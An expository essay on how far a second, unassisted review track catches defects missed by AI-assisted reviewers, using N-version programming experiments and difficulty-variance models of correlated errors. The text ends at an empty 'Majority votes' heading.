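# Shared errors in AI-assisted and unassisted review, and how far a second review track protects

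## Two review tracks and what it means for them to be independent

Courts, regulators and other public bodies review large numbers of similar cases, and an AI system can now read each case file first and recommend a verdict to the human reviewer. Reviewers who see AI output on a case before they decide it make up the assisted track. A body may also keep an unassisted track, a second group of reviewers who are meant to decide the same cases without seeing any AI output. It pays for both because each may catch errors the other misses, and how often that happens depends on whether the two tracks go wrong on the same cases.

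A reviewer can err by clearing a case that has a defect (a miss) or by stopping a case that has none (a false alarm). A joint miss occurs when both tracks clear the same defective case, and a second track exists to prevent this error.

### Why keep reviewers who work without AI

When a defendant in a debt case does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest, and court staff check the papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that the Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 such requests a year to its staff, who spend about four minutes on each and have more than a dozen legal requirements to verify. The team audited 188 requests that the court had granted and found that 4% had a defect that should have barred judgment, such as an expired limitation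 period. In the part of the sample drawn from all requests, the court had turned down none, although six had a defect this serious.

The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, which marks each requirement as satisfied or not and cites the relevant passages in the file. They randomly divided 66 law students into two groups and gave the assistant to one. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often on average and took about a quarter less time. In each group, eleven reviews concerned a case with a defect that should have barred judgment. Students let three of these through without the assistant and two with it. Eleven reviews are too few to rank the groups on misses, and the students had up to ten minutes per case, whereas court staff have four, but accuracy over all requirements was clearly higher with the assistant.

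Even if assistance improves reviewers, an unassisted track is useful partly because assistance also introduces mistakes. The students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they followed some on points that students without the assistant got right. These cases were spread across the requirements, with only a few on any one. A reviewer who never sees a recommendation cannot follow it. Worledge and colleagues also needed the unassisted group to measure the assistant's effect on accuracy. An office that gives the AI output to every reviewer has no such comparison group.

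People who have seen both kinds of review describe a similar pattern. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, placed AI-written reviews beside human ones and surveyed the participants. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of the committee members who responded thought the AI review had raised problems a human would have struggled to spot, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a human would probably have noticed. These are impressions, and nobody checked them against known errors in the papers.

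Some organisations keep AI out of part of their reviewing for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran two policies on reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs). Under one, in ICML's words, "Use of LLMs for reviewing is strictly prohibited"; under the other, reviewers could use them to understand a paper and polish their text. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers based the policies on the research community's preferences, and they mention author consent as one of the points in dispute. A policy with that aim succeeds if reviewers follow it, even if they misjudge papers. A track that a court keeps as a safeguard has to meet a harder standard, because it must stop defective cases that the other track would have let through. At the present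 four minutes per request, one extra pass over the Los Angeles docket would also take about 2,000 staff hours a year.

### A rule that requires separate checks

The European Union's AI Act requires separate human checking in one area, remote biometric identification, where a system compares, for instance, a face with the faces in a database. Under Article 14(5), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on the system's identification unless it "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". These people must have the skill, training and authority for the task. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It will apply from 2 December 2027, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives for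 this class of system.

"Separately" is a weaker condition here than it sounds. Under *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), both people can come from the same organisation, one of them can be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries of the two checks could be enough. Neither text requires the system's match to be hidden from the second checker. Both people confirm an identification that the AI has already made, so both are in the assisted track. An organisation that also wanted an unassisted track would have to set one up itself.

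### How two verdicts become one decision

Any body with two verdicts on a case needs a rule for combining them. Designers of safety equipment often let either verdict stop the process. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes how parallel channels in nuclear plants read the plant data separately and how any one of them can trigger a shut-down. Article 14(5) has the same structure, since a single refusal to confirm blocks the action. Under such a rule, a defect gets through only if both tracks miss it, but a false alarm by either track stops a sound case. A rule that stops a case only when both tracks object reduces false alarms but lets through every defect that either track misses.

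Many bodies send disagreements to an adjudicator instead. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI Laboratory's fingerprint unit did this. A second examiner had to verify every identification. If the two disagreed, they first discussed the print. If they still disagreed, the unit chief had each of them write a ridge-by-ridge analysis and study the other's. If that failed, a third examiner joined them, and a dispute that remained could go to a specially convened board. Verification was optional for exclusions, the finding that a print does not come from a given person, so the procedure gave much more protection against wrong matches than against wrong exclusions.

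Adjudication misses defective cases that both tracks clear, because the adjudicator sees only the cases on which the tracks disagree.

In a hypothetical office, both tracks review the same 10,000 filings, of which 500 are seriously defective. The assisted track misses 5% of the defective filings, or 25, and the unassisted track misses 10%, or 50. A filing passes only if both tracks clear it. If the tracks' misses are independent, both tracks will miss 0.5% of the defective filings (5% times 10%), an average of 2.5 per batch. The assisted track alone would pass 25, so adding the second track would remove nine-tenths of those misses.

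That multiplication assumes that the unassisted reviewers miss 10% of the 25 filings that got past the assisted reviewers, just as they miss 10% of defects in general. The two miss rates alone don't show whether this is true. Anywhere from none to all of the 25 could pass both tracks, depending on how many are among the 50 that the unassisted track missed. If all 25 are, the second track has caught nothing new.

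We keep the assumption for now and extend it to false alarms. Suppose the assisted track wrongly stops 300 of the 9,500 sound filings, the unassisted track wrongly stops 400, and an adjudicator wrongly decides one in ten disagreements.

| Rule | Defective filings that pass (of 500) | Sound filings stopped (of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted track alone | 25 | 300 |
| Unassisted track alone | 50 | 400 |
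| Either track can stop a filing | 2.5 | about 687 |
| Both tracks must object | 72.5 | about 13 |
| Adjudicator decides disagreements | 9.5 | about 80 |

Compared with the either-can-stop rule, adjudication lets through about 600 more sound filings and seven more defective ones, and the adjudicator has to read about 745 filings. Which rule an office should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of error does and to whom. In a debt court, a false alarm delays a creditor with a valid claim, while a miss can leave a defendant with a judgment that the law did not allow.

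When both tracks stop the same sound filings, the either-can-stop rule holds up fewer of them, as few as 400 in this example, but when both clear the same defective filings, more of those get through and the 2.5 in the table rises.

### Independence and conditional independence

The errors of two tracks are independent if knowing that one track erred on a case does not change the chance that the other did. Multiplying the tracks' miss rates gives the chance that both miss a problem only if their errors are independent.

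Independence is easy to confuse with a weaker property, conditional independence, which is independence among cases of the same difficulty. Suppose two delivery drivers read the same house numbers from the road on separate evenings and never speak to each other. Half of the houses are on lit streets, where each driver misreads 1 number in 100, and half are on dark streets, where each misreads 19 in 100. Each driver therefore misreads 10% over the whole route. Their errors are conditionally independent because, once you know whether a house is on a lit or a dark street, learning that the first driver misread its number tells you nothing more about whether the second did.

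Over the whole route, the two drivers' errors are correlated. Suppose you learn that the first driver misread a number, but you don't know the street. There is a 95% chance that the street was dark, so the chance that the second driver misread the number too rises from 10% to about 18%. About 1.8% of all the numbers are misread by both drivers, compared with the 1% you would get by multiplying their error rates. The drivers didn't copy each other. Their errors are correlated because they drove the same dark streets, just as two review tracks' errors are correlated because they review the same hard files.

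Software engineers met this problem early because a spare copy protects against a worn-out machine part but not against a mistake in a program, which the copy also contains. So they had several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each output, which is called N-version programming. They needed to know how often the versions failed together, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 experiment.

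Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, observe that when early practitioners called software versions independent, they mainly meant that the teams writing them did not communicate. These practitioners then seem to have assumed that the versions would also fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues call this literature's use of the word "profligate" and reserve its strict sense for statistics. In the model they review, even ideally separate teams achieve only conditional independence, meaning that their programs fail independently on any given input. Across all inputs, the programs still fail together more often than the product of their failure rates predicts, unless every input is equally hard.

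### Separate employers and shared errors

For reviewers, independence of process is usually organisational. It depends on who employs them, who instructs them and who can overrule them. A legislator can require it and an auditor can check it on paper. Independence of errors concerns which cases the reviewers get wrong, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

Reviewers who work for different organizations can still make the same error. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI Laboratory matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI arrested him. The print belonged to another man, Ouhnane Daoud. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, a court-appointed fingerprint expert, who did not answer to the FBI, made the same misidentification. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists among the primary causes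 an unusual similarity between details of Mayfield's print and Daoud's, which could mislead an examiner from any employer. An expert who knows that the FBI has declared a match may also lean towards it, and we cannot separate the two explanations from a single case.

The Spanish National Police told the FBI in April that the print was not Mayfield's, but the FBI failed to re-examine its identification before the arrest in May. The Spanish reviewers had caught the error, but no rule gave them the power to stop the case.

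Two checks also don't need separate employers to fail on different occasions. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles, so that whatever defeats one is less likely to defeat the other. Among human reviewers, the information each one receives matters as much as the employer. In a standard FBI verification, the second examiner received the first examiner's documentation and so knew the conclusion, although the laboratory's procedures described the work as an "independent application" of the method. After the Mayfield error, the laboratory added blind verification for the cases with the greatest risk of error. In blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

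Blind checking removes the influence of the first verdict, but the fingerprint is still as hard to judge. In an FBI study of examiners' accuracy, different participants judged the same comparisons separately, much as in a blind verification. The second judgments exposed every false identification but only most of the wrong exclusions.

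## What happened when programs were written independently

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. In their scheme, several separately written versions of a program all run on every input, and a voting routine takes the majority's output as correct. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a vote among three versions goes wrong on about three inputs in a million.

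That figure depends on separate teams making different mistakes. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Avizienis as calling this the "fundamental conjecture" of the method. He held that if teams work independently, the faults they leave behind should rarely cause similar errors in two or more versions. He also expected the method to save money, because a vote among the versions would mask faults without anyone paying to find them.

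Engineers were already relying on pairs of independently written programs by the mid-1980s. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A review office follows the same rule if either track can stop a filing.

### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted the conjecture because people who work separately on a difficult problem still tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as boundary conditions. They designed an experiment to test it and reported the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of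 radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions (for instance, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation.

Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

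Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, according to the original table, though some later accounts imply that there were only three. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. The number of shared failures expected under independence can be calculated from each version's failure rate. Knight and Leveson did not print that number, but a 2026 blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, puts it at 127, about a tenth of what they observed. Knight and Leveson did print a test statistic of 100.51, which is the gap between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations. A value of 2.33 would have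 been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The result is clearest in individual pairs of programs. One of the Virginia versions failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine versions failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two would most likely never have failed on the same input.

### Shared faults and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and roughly half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but near zero the cosine hardly changes as the angle does, so two different small angles can look equal after rounding. Several others had to test whether three points lie on a straight line, and they checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson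 attributed these errors to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification.

Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input in only eight cases. Conversely, programs with apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, failed on the same inputs.

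One cause of these shared failures is the logic of the problem, which has little to do with how people think. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes an output that is "true" whenever any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in calculating one condition affects the output only when all the others are false, so two programs with different mistakes tend to fail on the same inputs. The interceptor problem contains many such combinations, and Bishop estimates that they could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred. He calls the problem "something of a 'worst case'" for this effect. Part of the tenfold excess in 1986 may therefore come from the structure of this problem, and a different program might have shown less.

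### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Their main charge was that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as the group practised it at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They argued that the student programmers had followed no common development standard, that an acceptance test of 200 cases was too short, and that a six-page specification for a small problem left little room for diversity. They also cited their own later experiment, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, they had found only one identical pair.

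Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 that the UCLA group had counted faults but had not published any test of whether the failures coincided, and only coincident failures defeat a vote. When the group tested its accepted programs further, it found five more faults, two of which were an identical pair. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs in the 1986 experiment and on 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though Knight and Leveson concede that Kelly may have chosen difficult cases. The students had tested their programs before the acceptance test, which was only a condition for entering the experiment. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams fewer ways to differ.

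Joseph had also objected that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the wrong versions agree with each other. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it cannot deliver an answer when one is needed.

The reply is convincing on independence, because the critics had no measurements of their own to counter the 1986 result. It is less conclusive on whether better methods reduce shared faults, since Knight and Leveson could say only that nobody had run a controlled comparison. Bishop reviews evidence that gives the critics some support. In a flight-control experiment that Lyu reported in 1993, a strict protocol and heavier testing left about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with about 3 in the 1986 programs. After the first of that experiment's two acceptance tests, three versions voting together were on average about 13 times as reliable as a single version, or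 58 times if the voting system could also correct errors.

### The NASA study and a repetition in Hong Kong

In 1985 NASA sponsored a larger experiment, in which Kelly took part. Twenty two-person teams of graduate students at four universities wrote software for an aircraft navigation instrument that has to estimate acceleration from eight sensors even when some break. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) compared the reliability of voting systems built from these programs with that of single versions, after more than 900,000 operational tests. According to Knight and Leveson, the data led to the same conclusion as their own, that the versions did not fail independently.

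Bishop reports that the average triple failed only a quarter as often as a single version. Depending on the state of the sensors, between 60% and 80% of triples masked every failure, while one triple in ten reduced failures by 20% or less. The teams had made many near-identical mistakes, largely because they misunderstood the specification or the problem. Two dissimilar faults also caused many joint failures, because both were in the module that detects broken sensors and both tended to cause errors when a sensor's status changed.

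Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, gave the same problem to 34 undergraduate teams in Hong Kong. The teams worked from a later specification, free of most of the early mistakes, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 test cases before acceptance. Only four of the 34 programs failed in 100,000 further tests, and two or more failed together 57 times. Given their failure counts, about 63 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The totals agree partly by luck, since one pair of programs failed together 25 times when about eight would be expected by chance, and another pair never did when 17 would be expected. Four faulty programs are too few to show much about independence, but the results do suggest that a cleaner specification and longer testing can leave few shared failures.

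### Several versions or one good one

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of extra versions but do not necessarily remove it. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that a vote among several ordinary versions is still likely to be more reliable than a single version on which a company has spent the same total effort. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) sets out his argument and tests it on published data. In the 1986 experiment, the average group of three versions failed about 19 times less often than the average single version. If failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. On these figures, Hatton's argument holds as long as the extra effort improves a single version by less than a factor of 19.

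Littlewood and colleagues examined whether the advantage persists as the versions improve by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time. The advantage fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose to 59 after ten. In the NASA data, the advantage was smaller when single versions were more reliable. Voting cut failures 64-fold in a sensor state where single versions failed about six times in a thousand, but only halved them in a state where single versions failed about four times in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to study this, but they found the data sufficient to reject the claim that several versions are always better value for money.

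In 2001, Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that he asked whether a team with limited time and money should write one reliable program or three that vote on the result, and that his answer was almost always one. Sha and Hatton disagree about how much extra effort improves a single program, which depends on the program and the team. Offices that review cases have a similar choice. The Los Angeles court could use 2,000 staff hours a year for a second pass, or give its present reviewers eight minutes per request instead of four.

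### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Students wrote the 27 versions in the 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their makers have since replaced with newer ones. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case acceptance test. Most of the others delivered no usable program or crashed, and four gave wrong answers.

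The 48 admitted versions then ran on one million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. At least two versions failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 such inputs expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 29.2, again far beyond what chance could explain.

Many of the 21 faulty versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Phi, the correlation between two records of error, is 1 when the records are identical, and it was 1 for 121 of the 210 pairs. This count is possible only if sixteen versions shared one set of failures and two others shared a different set. A third of all the admitted programs therefore failed on the same inputs. Changing the tool or the language helped little. Among pairs of faulty versions, 55% of those from different agent tools had identical failures, compared with 65% of those from the same tool. Pairs written in different languages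 had identical failures 55% of the time.

The faults were concentrated in two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also covers them. A program that uses the larger circle can wrongly conclude that the points do not fit. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a mistaken shortcut in geometry, like the forgotten 180 degrees in 1986.

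The acceptance test was unlikely to catch these failures. The sixteen identical versions each failed on about 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random cases about 92% of the time.

### One very bad version and 27 perfect ones

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 versions and counted a triple as failing on an input when at least two of its versions failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for triples, and 11,844 triples never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

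One program accounts for a large part of the improvement from voting. It failed on 10,469 inputs, 56% of all the failures across the 48 versions. Voting removes most of the damage from such an outlier because the other two versions usually outvote it. With that program included, the mean for triples is two-thirds lower than the mean for single versions. Without it, the single-version mean falls to about 173, and the mean for triples, which still includes those containing the bad program, is about a quarter lower than that.

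The same program also makes the versions look more independent than they were. Because it fails so often, many of its failures would coincide with those of other versions by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures that independence predicts. Without it, the prediction drops to about 30 while the observed number is still at least 419, so the excess is about fourteenfold rather than the published 3.7-fold.

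The 27 perfect versions shift the averages the other way. The 10,296 triples with at least two of them always produce the correct result. The remaining 7,000 triples had at least two faulty versions. Voting eliminated all failures in 1,548 of these because no two versions failed on the same input. The other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs, so a typical failing triple did no better than a typical faulty version alone. Voting did not change the median number of failures, which was zero for both single versions and triples.

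Comparing the two experiments gives a sense of how much the shared faults reduced reliability. The figures are failures per million inputs. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different reference programs and different random inputs in each experiment.

| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
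| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Mean failures of a single version | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a voting triple | 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their triples failed more than three times as often as the students' triples. The students' mistakes were more varied, so other versions outvoted more of them. Voting among the agents' programs was still better than choosing one at random, since 68% of triples never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Choosing an OpenAI Codex program would have been better still, because none of its eleven admitted versions failed, but nobody could have known that before the million tests.

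### From programs to case reviewers

The finding most likely to apply to review is that people can work separately and still make mistakes on the same cases. The programmers in Virginia and Irvine were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. Reviewers who share legal training and read the same files have at least as much in common as those programmers did. An office that plans to check one AI vendor's system with another's also has no guarantee that the two systems will make mistakes on different cases.

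Review also lacks a protection that software sometimes has. When two faulty programs produce different wrong outputs, the voter that compares them at least detects a problem. But a reviewer's verdict is usually yes or no, so if both tracks clear a defective filing, their verdicts agree, even if one overlooked an expired deadline and the other misread the contract. Joseph's objection that only matching errors defeat a vote is not reassuring here, because two misses always match.

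Review also has a close counterpart to Bishop's hidden errors. A reviewer who overlooks three of a filing's four defects can still reach the right verdict, but a filing with one defect gives each reviewer only one chance to stop it. Both tracks will therefore tend to miss filings with a single defect, even if the reviewers have quite different weaknesses.

The size of the excess does not carry over to review, because reviewers err far more often than these programs did. The number of filings missed by both tracks cannot exceed the number missed by the better track. In the hypothetical office, there would be 2.5 joint misses on average if the tracks erred independently, and the assisted track misses 25 filings, so the excess can be tenfold at most. A tenfold excess like the one in 1986 would mean that the unassisted track caught none of the defects the assisted track missed.

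Shared errors are easier to measure when errors are frequent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot confirm independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. But an office whose reviewers miss 5% or 10% of defects can expect to see joint misses in a sample of manageable size.

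Reviewers also change, whereas the programs stayed fixed through all one million inputs. People learn from corrections, tire towards the end of a shift and pick up habits from colleagues, so a measurement of how often two tracks err together may be out of date a year later.

The most awkward difference is that both experiments had a reference program that settled every case. Even so, the right answer was sometimes open to argument. Ron and colleagues found that the specification, which both experiments shared, is unclear about how to measure an angle in two of the fifteen conditions. Some of the Gemini versions chose a reading that is equivalent to the reference program's in exact arithmetic, but rounding gave a different result in very close cases, and the researchers counted these as failures. Many legal requirements leave more room for interpretation than this, and an office that scores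 its reviewers against one senior lawyer's reading will count some reasonable disagreements as misses.

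## How the chance of a shared miss is calculated

The year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically why programs written by separate teams will usually fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, they reasoned that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and that this alone makes failures coincide. The same reasoning applies to reviewers and leads to a formula for the joint miss rate.

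### From a single filing to the whole docket

Some reviewers in the assisted track would catch the defect in a given filing and others would miss it. The track's difficulty function gives the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from the track would miss the defect in each filing. This probability might be 1% for an expired deadline on the first page and 60% for a flaw that shows only when the reader compares two annexes. The unassisted track has its own difficulty function over the same filings.

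Suppose the assisted track has a 60% chance of missing a particular filing and the unassisted track a 70% chance. If the two reviewers work separately, their verdicts on that filing are conditionally independent, and the chance that both miss it is 60% times 70%, or 42%.

The joint miss rate is the average of these products over all the defective filings. An office usually knows only each track's average miss rate, and the average of the products generally differs from the product of the averages. The difference between them is the covariance. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the two tracks' probabilities of missing filing x, and E means the average over all defective filings, then

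E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Each filing has a miss probability for each track, which may lie above or below that track's average. The covariance is the product of these two differences from the average, averaged over all the filings. A filing that is harder than average for both tracks, or easier than average for both, adds a positive amount. A filing that is harder than average for one track and easier for the other adds a negative amount.

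The formula follows from the definition of covariance, so it is exact as long as the reviewers decide each filing separately. The multiplication in the first version of the filings example is the special case in which the covariance is zero.

### When both reviewers come from the same population

Eckhardt and Lee treated each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write for the same task. Two programs from the same population have the same difficulty function, which Eckhardt and Lee called the "intensity of coincident errors". The covariance of their difficulties is therefore the variance of that function, the average squared distance from its mean. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. The programs fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

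They illustrated this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The extra percentage point is the variance in the chance of tails. For the two delivery drivers, the variance between lit and dark streets is 0.81%, so both misread about 1.8% of the house numbers rather than 1%.

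The chance of a shared miss depends on how much difficulty varies from case to case, and that variation can be large even when the error rate is low. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues gives an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A program drawn at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs drawn at random fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would give. Nearly all of the joint failures come from two inputs that together make up less than 1% of use. A random program fails 60% of the time on one of these inputs and 70% of the time on the other.

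Even a mild spread of difficulty across inputs can mean that a majority vote needs many more programs to be reliable. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest cause 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With coincident errors, it would take seventeen. No data on real programs existed at the time, so they chose a distribution that seemed plausible to them. The figures show how sensitive the result is to the spread of difficulty and do not estimate any actual system.

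### When the two tracks work differently

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) drops the assumption that all programs come from a single population. When two teams must use different languages or testing methods, their programs come from two populations, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance between these functions can be positive, zero or negative. If the inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Assisted and unassisted review tracks are likewise two populations.

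Littlewood and Miller showed that a negative covariance is possible, but that does not make it likely. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller twice calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from real data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment on planting errors in programs, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Anyone who wants to rely on one needs to measure the tracks first.

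The model also gives a more modest reason to use different methods. If two methods are equally reliable on average, one version from each will, on average, fail together no more often than two versions from the same method. This holds when either version can trigger the safe action, as in a reactor shut-down system or an office where either track can stop a filing. It does not always hold for a majority vote among three versions, where, according to the review, three methods sometimes do worse than one.

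The version of this theory closest to case review concerns checking programs for faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) considers two procedures, such as testing and inspection, applied to the same program. Each procedure has its own probability of missing each fault. Applying one procedure twice can never do better than two independent checks would, because a fault missed the first time was probably hard for that procedure to detect. Two different procedures can do better than independent checks if the faults that are hard for one to detect are easy for the other. The researchers considered this more plausible for checking programs than for writing them.

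They also distinguished finding many faults from making a program more reliable, because some faults cause far more failures than others. A review office can apply the same distinction by weighting each defect by the harm it would do. If hard defects do more harm than ordinary ones, a joint miss rate that counts every defect equally will understate the damage from shared misses.

### Ordinary and hard filings

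Now suppose that 450 of the hypothetical office's 500 defective filings are ordinary and 50 are hard, for example because the defect appears only when a reviewer compares two documents. Unassisted reviewers miss 5% of the ordinary filings and 55% of the hard ones, while assisted reviewers miss 2% and 32%. The overall miss rates are still 10% for the unassisted track and 5% for the assisted one.

| Type of defective filing | Number | Unassisted track misses | Assisted track misses | Both tracks miss |
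|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 450 | 22.5 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Hard | 50 | 27.5 | 16 | 8.8 |
| All | 500 | 50 | 25 | 9.25 |

The joint miss rate is 1.85%, so about 9 defective filings pass. Multiplying the average miss rates gives 0.5%, or 2.5 filings, and the covariance of the two difficulty functions adds the other 1.35 percentage points. The hard filings are a tenth of the defects but make up 95% of the joint misses.

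The second track now catches about 63% of the 25 filings that the assisted track misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if the two tracks' misses were independent. Sixteen of those 25 are hard, so the filings that most need a second opinion are mostly ones that unassisted reviewers also find hard.

Phi, the correlation between the two tracks' records of misses, is only about 0.21, but joint misses are 3.7 times as frequent as they would be if the tracks missed filings independently. Phi cannot reach 1 when one track misses twice as many filings as the other, and its highest possible value here is about 0.69. A given phi also increases joint misses by a larger factor when misses are rarer. With miss rates of 0.5% and 1%, a phi of 0.21 would make joint misses about 30 times as frequent as under independence.

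Improving each track separately may do little to reduce shared misses. Suppose training eliminates every miss on ordinary filings in both tracks. The assisted track's misses would then fall from 25 to 16 and the unassisted track's from 50 to 27.5, but shared misses would fall only from 9.25 to 8.8. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but can also make the programs less diverse.

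A second track that differs from the first is not always better than another of the same kind. Two assisted reviewers who judged each filing separately would both miss about 5 of the 500 defects, compared with 9 for the mixed pair, because assisted reviewers miss fewer hard filings in this example. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where a diverse but less reliable second version can leave a system worse off than two versions made by the better method. The figure of 5 is a best case because it assumes the two reviewers are conditionally independent, which they are not if both see the same AI recommendation and a mistake in it can mislead them both.

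### When the assisted track is strong on hard filings

Suppose instead that the assisted track misses 5.5% of the ordinary filings and 0.5% of the hard ones. This might happen if the AI system compares documents reliably but distracts reviewers from simpler defects. The assisted track's overall miss rate is still 5%, and the unassisted track is unchanged. About 1.2 ordinary filings and 0.1 hard ones get past both tracks. The joint miss rate is 0.275%, so about 1.4 defective filings pass, compared with 2.5 if the tracks' misses were independent.

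The covariance is negative because the assisted track is strongest where the unassisted track is weakest. The office could not have learned this from the two average miss rates, which are the same in all three versions of the example.

In this office, between 0 and 25 defective filings can pass both tracks. Compared with independence, a negative covariance could reduce that number by at most 2.5, while a positive one could increase it by as many as 22.5. An office that assumes independence without checking could therefore underestimate its shared misses by much more than it could overestimate them.

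### Majority votes

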